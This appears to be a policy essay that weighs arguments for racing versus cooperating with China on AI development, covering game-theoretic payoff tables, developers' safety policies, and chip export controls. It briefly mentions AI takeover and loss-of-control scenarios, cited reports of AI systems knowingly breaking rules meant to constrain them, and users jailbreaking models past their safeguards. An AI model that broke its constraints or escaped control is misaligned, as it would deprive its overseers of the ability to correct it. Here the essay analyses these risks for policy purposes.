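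These games are weak evidence about what real governments and companies would do. The rules encouraged a race from the start by giving each team its own conditions for winning. The three facilitators also designed the game and helped write the study, and they filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were from Europe or North America, including those who played Chinese leaders, and many worked in AI or were training to. Still, even players who knew about the dangers of AI didn't delay a release when they had the chance.

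### Rules and company policies

Evidence from outside the laboratory consists mostly of what people have said and written. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the idea of a race has persuaded many policymakers to give up safety rules for speed. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

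These examples show that politicians used the race as an argument against regulation, but not how much difference the argument made. The ban on state regulation never became law.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, also argues that giving up safety rules is a poor way to win. The measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping the rules would soon disappear. But a small gap can support the opposite conclusion, because if China is only months behind, a delay of a few months could erase the American lead.

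Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make sure that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

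Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

Each company's reasoning makes sense on its own, because holding back a dangerous system protects people less when a similar one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all, much as participants in the experiment copied their rivals' unsafe choices. The clauses only allow the companies to lower their safeguards, so they are evidence of competitive pressure but not that standards have actually fallen.

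### Safety that also improves the product

Safety and usefulness often improve together. Customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, so competition gives companies a reason to work on both. Training with human feedback made chatbots both more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. Abiri adds that companies report faster development under well-designed rules, because they know what the law expects. However, much of the research on whether regulation encourages innovation is about environmental rules, which may not be a good guide to AI.

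This is a good reason to doubt that racing lowers every kind of safety. Companies will take precautions that pay for themselves even in a fierce race. The danger is that they will skip precautions that don't, such as holding back a finished model for months of extra testing. Customers are unlikely to pay a company for reducing a small chance of catastrophe, because they can't notice it as quickly as they notice an unreliable model, or at all.

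### Whether a clear leader can afford caution

Another objection is that a developer with a large lead can take more care, which is part of the case for competing to stay ahead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. With public information, the leader chooses complete safety if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity. In the example where *μ* is 2, this happens in 77% of races at an enmity of 0.25, but only 25% at an enmity of 1.

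A large lead may also make the other side reckless, because a country that expects to lose badly has less to lose by taking risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work that found a larger gap makes a race more dangerous when the rivals are very hostile.

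The United States also doesn't have such a lead in models. Asia Society estimates the lead at two to three months, which would leave little time for extra safety work. A larger lead would give developers more time, but they would still have to choose to spend it on safety.

### The race between American companies

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The race among companies may be more intense, since the leading American developers' main rivals are one another. An agreement with China would not remove that pressure, but American law could remove much of it, because all of the developers would have to follow the same rules and none would lose ground by obeying. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because shared limits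 make it easier for each of them to be careful.

The two races are hard to separate in practice, however, because opponents of such rules often cite the race with China. Rules that slowed all American companies equally could still reduce their lead over Chinese developers. How much that would matter depends on how long the delay lasted and whether China adopted similar rules.

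## What are the arguments for developing AI cooperatively?

The main argument for cooperation is that the United States and China would both lose from a war or from an AI that nobody controls, and that racing makes these outcomes more likely. If so, each country would be better off holding back, as long as the other did too. The strength of this argument depends on how likely those disasters are and how much a country would suffer if its rival cheated. It also depends on the kind of cooperation, which can range from telephone warnings to a shared laboratory.

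### From shared warnings to a joint laboratory

The least demanding form of cooperation is for countries to warn each other about incidents, such as an AI system that its operators can't shut down. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and what information to pass on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a common definition. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies keep secret.

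Countries could also share safety research. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share ways of aligning AI systems, which means making them pursue the goals their developers intend. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share a solution even if it gets nothing back.

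Common standards require a greater commitment from each side, because developers have to follow them. Governments might agree, for example, on which tests a model must pass before release. Mutual limits require even more, since each country gives up something it could otherwise do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

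The most demanding form of cooperation is a joint laboratory, perhaps with a monopoly on the most advanced research. American officials proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. A more recent example is ITER, a nuclear fusion project in which rival powers share the costs. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private startups are on course to overtake it. A joint AI laboratory that moved this slowly would reduce the danger only if nobody outside it could move faster.

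### Agreements between developers

Companies can cooperate even if their governments don't. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and executives together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Under the fifth, "race avoidance", teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed. But the principle didn't define corner-cutting or include any penalty, and their companies went on to compete fiercely.

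Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why good intentions might not be enough to make AI safe. Companies usually have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. These incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. If being first is also valuable, each company may spend less on safety than it would like.

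Cooperation in this sense means that every company maintains an acceptable level of safety while still competing on everything else. It differs from price fixing because a race to neglect safety hurts both companies and their customers, whereas a price war hurts companies but helps customers, which is why the law forbids companies from agreeing to end one.

Such agreements have worked in other industries, though not always. American nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects their plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues say it is generally considered more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can punish nuclear companies that fall short. This suggests that agreements between AI companies would work better with government support.

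### Two versions of the same choice

Whether an agreement could last depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. The two tables below use numbers from *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, but replace the paper's unnamed agents with the two countries. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers only show how each country ranks the outcomes.

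In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side gains by racing whatever the other does:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it. The countries would need penalties for racing large enough to make holding back the better choice.

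In an **assurance game**, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 5 by holding back and only 3 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing too. Both countries might therefore hold back or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. The obstacle to cooperation here is mistrust, and good evidence that the other side is keeping its promise could be enough to persuade each country to hold back.

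According to Askell and colleagues, a country should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected payoff than not cooperating, given the probability *p* that the other side will cooperate. In the assurance game above, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the United States should hold back if *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough to justify holding back.

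The required level of trust depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back while the other side raced. If that outcome were worth −10 instead of 0, the United States would have to be at least 85% sure that China would hold back too. Two people can therefore agree that this is an assurance game and still disagree about whether an agreement would be safe to sign.

### How the payoffs might change

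*Against racing to AGI* begins with four assumptions that people who favour racing usually make:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. A rival is already racing or soon will be.

Under these assumptions, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then turn it into the assurance game in three steps.

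The first argument for cooperation is that several things could go wrong if both sides race, which lowers the payoff for that outcome from 2 to 1. An AI could take over, or someone could use an obedient one to seize power. A rival could start a war to stop its development. Successive disruptions could cause institutions to collapse, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control without any single failure. Solving alignment would remove only the risk of an AI takeover. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however fast the technology advances.

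Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and that lead would be hard to keep if rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. The country might also lose control of its own AI. Finally, they raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce all of these risks and make war less likely.

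The first step alone doesn't change which game the countries are playing, because with a payoff of 1 for a mutual race, each side would still prefer to race whatever the other did. Showing that a race is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that a country should hold back. Advocates of cooperation also have to show that mutual restraint is better than winning alone, which depends on the second and third steps, where the evidence is less certain. Someone who thinks the winner would dominate and could control its AI has no reason to accept the new payoffs.

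Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. This argument is supported by the fact that China is not clearly pushing for AGI, but it would no longer be persuasive if China started to.

### Assumptions that undermine the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also start by accepting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by supporters of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race would bring three dangers that make it self-defeating.

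The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk in only three ways:

- China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the data centres and electricity it would need.
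- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. The United States loses its lead if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The first assumption therefore implies very fast improvement, which would leave researchers little time to learn how to control each new system. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would also be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one.

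The third danger is to the winner's own political system. The few people who controlled such an AI could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race an assurance game. Their reasoning is hard to reject for anyone who wants superintelligence in order to dominate. It is much weaker against officials who mainly want the world to use American chips and software, because that goal doesn't depend on the assumption that superintelligence would bring dominance.

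The argument also depends on probabilities that Katzke and Futerman do not try to estimate. They give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if the United States doesn't. If American officials think both outcomes are equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China developing it to 5% would reverse the decision, but one that reduced it to 15% would not. So the dangers can make a good agreement attractive even when restraint without one would not be sensible.

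Katzke and Futerman think that countries could make such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI development, so each side could check on the other. This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the companies aiming for superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers. The difficulty of checking is therefore a serious weakness in their case.

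### Defeat, war or loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not assume that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. They need only the possibility, because fear of it could be enough to start a race. Their argument has four premises:

1. At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States.
2. A race makes war more likely.
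3. A race makes it more likely that people lose control of AI.
4. China is not yet clearly racing to superintelligence, but American efforts to win could provoke it.

They conclude that the United States should work on safety, both alone and with others, and avoid starting a race.

The first premise is true, and it matters in practice because the gap between American and Chinese models is small. But it doesn't favour cooperation on its own, because a country that might lose a race is even more likely to lose if it slows down alone. The risk of defeat is a reason for restraint only if the other side is not racing or would agree to stop, so this part of the argument depends on the fourth premise.

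To support the second premise, Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to war. Military AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. If one side's AI suddenly began improving very fast, the other might fear it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

They also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A planned attack on data centres therefore seems unlikely at present. AI could more plausibly worsen a crisis that began for another reason, such as one over Taiwan, which makes a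 large share of the world's advanced chips.

Experts disagree most about the third premise. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. People might notice such an AI and stop it, so this is not a forecast of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. They also cite reports from the summer of 2026 on AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. These reports make the problem less hypothetical, but they don't show how often it would lead to disaster. The argument doesn't depend on a high probability, though, because even a small chance of human extinction would justify a good deal of caution.

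Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are two of the three authors of this paper, so its agreement with their earlier one is not independent support.

### When a pause serves each country's interests

Dung also contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which examines when two self-interested countries would pause. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. Whether the countries pause depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win.

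A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose two equally capable countries are both careful, so each has an even chance of winning safely. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, each can expect 0.5. Now suppose one country could guarantee victory by racing alone, but with a 15% chance of a catastrophe worth −*C*. It could then expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing is therefore worse than being careful if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

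Almost anyone who takes human extinction seriously would set *C* higher than that. But a government that thought the risk was 1% would need *C* to be above 49. People therefore disagree about racing largely because they disagree about the size of the risk.

Roussel and colleagues found four possible outcomes. Both countries pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little. In between, they face an assurance game, in which both may pause or both may race. In other cases, the leader pauses but the country behind races to catch up. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. It is hardest to sustain when the countries are nearly level, as the leading American and Chinese models are now, which counts against an early pause.

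Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little room for a pause now but think there will be more as people become more worried. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But public opinion is only indirect evidence of what governments believe, especially in China. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which carried out that polling and is campaigning for a ban.

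### Criminals, terrorists and other shared threats

Some dangers come from criminals and terrorists rather than from either government. Criminals can use an AI model developed in one country to attack banks or hospitals in the other, and a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

Rendall and colleagues call AI a potent tool for undermining computer defences, although it could also strengthen them. They cite, among other reports, two from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving AI agents. Developers try to prevent misuse of their models, but Bucknall and colleagues note that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Criminals may therefore be able to misuse models despite these safeguards.

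Each country is safer if developers in the other keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands, and this argument for cooperation doesn't require anyone to believe in superintelligence. The two governments have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Cooperating against cyberattacks is harder, because governments also use them against each other and won't want to reveal their methods or weaknesses. Cooperating against biological terrorism may be easier, since a pandemic could spread to both countries. In either case, the argument supports warnings and common safeguards much more than limits on AI development.

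### Open science, trade and a fair share

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China became the United States' largest foreign research partner in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Some of this work has benefited the whole field. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers.

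Trade brings similar gains, because customers have more choice and companies have a larger market. But the two sides may not gain equally. Joint ventures with American companies helped to build China's technology industry, and the first head of Microsoft's laboratory, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company. Anyone who cares mainly about America's lead will see that as a drawback. The benefits of open science and trade are a good reason not to cut all ties, but they don't show that countries should share their most advanced models.

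One argument for cooperation is fairness to people in other countries. A war or an uncontrolled AI would harm them too, yet they have no say in how fast the United States and China develop AI. If one country gained lasting dominance, everyone else would depend on its goodwill. A United Nations advisory body has called for shared computing infrastructure, which could let more countries develop and use AI.

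However, cooperation between the United States and China wouldn't necessarily be fair to other countries. The two could agree to keep others out, and a joint laboratory with a monopoly would concentrate power much as a victory by one side would. Competition can also spread the benefits of AI, as Chinese companies have done by releasing capable models that anyone can download. Fairness is a stronger reason to include more countries in an agreement and share what it produces than it is for the United States and China to make one.

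### What rivals can share without helping each other race

Critics worry that cooperation on safety would also help a rival build more capable AI. This can happen because some research, such as training with human feedback, improves both safety and capability.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks. Joint research could advance AI everywhere, help a rival more than the country sharing it, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate damage. They consider these risks in four areas of research:

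| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Standards and procedures | Defining an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Running a computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to develop more capable or harmful AI |
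| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or ways to improve a model |

They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on the first two areas, verification and standards, than on the last two. A method for confirming how much computing power someone used does little to make AI more capable, and standards mostly write down what all sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and developers can use what the testers learn to improve it. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks if told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

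Countries can reduce the risks by cooperating on narrower topics. They could jointly test whether models produce false or biased answers and leave out tests of cyberattacks. They could also develop verification tools in public and reward anyone who finds a flaw, which would make it harder for a partner to hide one. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see.

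These are judgements about each area, not measurements of how much a rival would gain. They are still enough to answer the broad claim that any cooperation on safety gives away capability, because countries can define an incident or describe a test procedure without doing so. But the four areas don't include methods for aligning AI, which Rendall and colleagues most want countries to share. A method that makes a powerful AI reliably follow instructions would also make it more useful to an army. Before sharing such a method, a government would have to decide whether a rival's AI would be a greater threat with it or without it.

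## What are the arguments for competing to stay ahead?

The main argument for competing is that very powerful AI could let an authoritarian government dominate other countries, so democracies should build it first. Supporters add that a lead would give time for safety work, that China might not keep an agreement, and that fast progress would bring cures and economic growth sooner. Some of these arguments work only if a country can win outright, while others only require it not to fall far behind.

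### Reaching powerful AI before authoritarian states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument for staying ahead in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He compared a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers and at least 20,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He also thinks the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

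Aschenbrenner also fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders or join a revolt, but robots programmed to obey would do neither. He prefers democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He names the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest concern because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against AI weapons, and that the leading country might pull further ahead by using each generation of AI to build the next. He thinks even a balance of power would not be enough, because each autocracy could still use its AI to repress its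 own people.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The Gulf War coalition had thousands of advanced weapons, not just better designs.

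The argument also only partly addresses repression. An American lead might protect other countries from China, but it would not by itself protect Chinese citizens, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. It also would not protect Americans from their own government. Amodei wants democracies to ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and domestic propaganda, and he counts AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats.

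*Against racing to AGI* separates the claim that winning is in a country's own interest from the claim that its victory would be better for the world. The first claim applies equally to China, which has as much reason as the United States to fear a dominant rival. Only the second favours democracies, and it depends on how a democracy would behave once nobody could resist it.

Both men also have a financial interest in the argument. Lawfare reported in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

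### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-month lead and a two-year lead could determine whether superintelligence is safe. A two-month lead would leave American developers no time to spare, but with two years they could pause for six months at a critical point, or devote much of their computing power to safety research, and still finish first. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this is why he can worry about racing and still support export controls. He said that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

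A related argument is that safety research needs advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI*, which sets out the case for racing before criticising it, gives two reasons: findings about weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and capable systems can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow work on making it safe.

Amodei (2026) no longer thinks this is a reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" for research, and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He therefore wants developers to slow down while the United States keeps its lead.

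It has been hard to test whether a leader would use its lead to improve safety. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks at the end of November. Asia Society estimated that American models were two to three months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is about half to two-thirds of that lead. But Amodei also asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on his competitors, which suggests that one company will not wait very long alone.

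People who want to go faster object that the United States' lead is so small that it could disappear if the country alone delayed. In September, Leavy (2026) attacked Amodei's proposals in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei's answer is to widen the lead by withholding chips from China.

### A stronger hand in negotiation

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Amodei proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain the lead and then share the benefits with countries that joined it.

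Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. But this history doesn't fit his plan well. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal of 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. The treaty shows that two leading powers can jointly restrain other countries, but not that one can dictate terms to its main rival.

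The timing of the offer would also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner himself expects a brief period in which the country that is behind has a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres. The offer would have to come after victory was clear but before the loser attacked. China would also have little reason to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be too powerful to be held to it.

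In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He still wants the United States to bargain from strength, by threatening restrictions he calls "throttling", but the deal he wants would bind both countries. It is easier to imagine China accepting such a deal than one it signs because it has already lost.

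### Whether China would keep an agreement

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build more would not have let either side win. A secret AI programme could let one side win if a few months' lead were decisive. He cites the limits on warships after the First World War as agreements that broke down while technology was changing fast, and points to the poor record of climate treaties.

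Critics of China often cite two statements Xi Jinping made in Washington in September 2015. He agreed with President Obama that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but within a few years American officials accused China of breaking that promise. He also said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but it later installed missiles there. A closer parallel to a secret AI project is the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which it kept running after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons.

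These cases are good evidence against relying on promises. But the hacking agreement had no inspections, the statement about the islands was not a treaty, and the biological weapons convention had no system for checking compliance. China also has reasons to doubt the United States, which left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Distrust on both sides is a reason to demand a way for each country to verify the other's compliance.

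Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to answer because it could apply even if each side could detect cheating. A country that discovers a violation also needs time to respond, so an agreement would be much safer if cheating took two years to produce a decisive advantage than if it took two months. Supporters of an agreement can reasonably want each country to stay capable enough to catch up if the other breaks it.

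### Earlier cures and economic growth

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and has suggested it could raise economic growth to 10 to 20% a year. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will do this much good, every year of delay will lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

If advanced AI could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. By this rough calculation, which counts only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expects smaller medical gains, or who also counts future generations, would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction in risk.

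This is a serious argument against delay for its own sake, but not a strong one for beating China. A new drug helps patients regardless of which country's AI discovered it. Competition may speed up the work, but many uses of AI in medicine and science do not require the riskiest research, such as letting AI systems design their successors. Countries could limit that research and keep competing on the rest.

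### Faster AGI and stable relations

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that speeding up AGI development could make relations between rival powers more stable. Her essay, *Racing Toward Clarity*, appeared in a 2025 collection from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Most writers on nuclear strategy worry instead that rapid AI progress will make war more likely.

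Rendall and colleagues cite her essay among several works on how AGI could reduce the risk of war. AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that distort decisions in a crisis, so fewer conflicts would start from a misunderstanding. If AGI arrived sooner, governments could also spend less time guessing what it will be able to do and preparing for the worst.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI would reliably improve decisions. A system short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and AI trained on human data can inherit human biases. Governments and other groups could also use AGI to deceive people on a large scale, which would make a crisis more confusing.

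Timing is also a problem, because the benefits arrive once AGI exists and leaders trust its advice, but much of the danger comes earlier, while each side fears the other will get there first. Faster development would shorten this period but leave less time to understand each advance. More clarity could even be dangerous if it showed one country that it was about to lose. Kreps's argument is therefore most convincing if the rivals reach AGI at about the same time, rather than if the United States wins.

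### How chip export controls are meant to work

Export controls on chips are the main American policy based on these arguments. Developers need many thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model and even more to serve its users. Nvidia and other American companies design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make them using specialised equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The American government can therefore restrict supply by requiring export licences.

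The October 2022 rules covered both the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Restricting chips limits how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, and restricting equipment makes it harder for Chinese factories to produce replacements.

Amodei calls blocking chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single step that democracies can take. He rejects the argument that selling chips helps America win by spreading its technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Both let developers get around limits on what they can legally import.

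### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls have probably slowed the growth of China's computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had five times as much supercomputer capacity as China in early 2025, among the systems Epoch tracked. That is consistent with the controls having an effect, but American companies were also investing far more, so the controls explain only part of the difference.

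The export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from making models close to the best American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The American government banned exports of the H800 to China in late 2023, after many had reached the country. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

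Chip controls cannprevent every way of catching up. For example, a developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling its models in violation of its rules. Distillation can spare a developer some of the expensive research behind the stronger model, but the developer still needs chips to train and run its own.

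None of this shows how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The gap between the two countries' models narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have closed completely if Chinese companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. The fairest conclusion is that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China but had no clear effect on the gap between the best models.

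### Whether the controls make China self-sufficient

The main objection to the controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese chip companies. A Chinese AI developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to accept worse ones from Huawei or Alibaba. If it can't, it buys Chinese chips and helps their makers improve.

Chinese chips can be useful without matching American ones. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He also estimated that manufacturing, memory and packaging made up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and that such chips made up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling all three costs would raise the cost of a data centre by at most about a quarter if the chip company's profit stayed the same. Less efficient chips would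 also use more electricity, but China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States.

But cost may matter less than quantity. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in large numbers. China was trying to make its own chips long before the controls, and it kept trying even when American ones were available. After Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling H20 chips to China in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. Selling chips to China would therefore give its developers more computing power and might not end its push for self-sufficiency.

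Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei expects the decisive period to come while China still lacks enough chips, in which case a temporary shortage could matter a great deal. If AGI takes another 15 years, the controls may mainly have given China a strong chip industry and another reason for hostility.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

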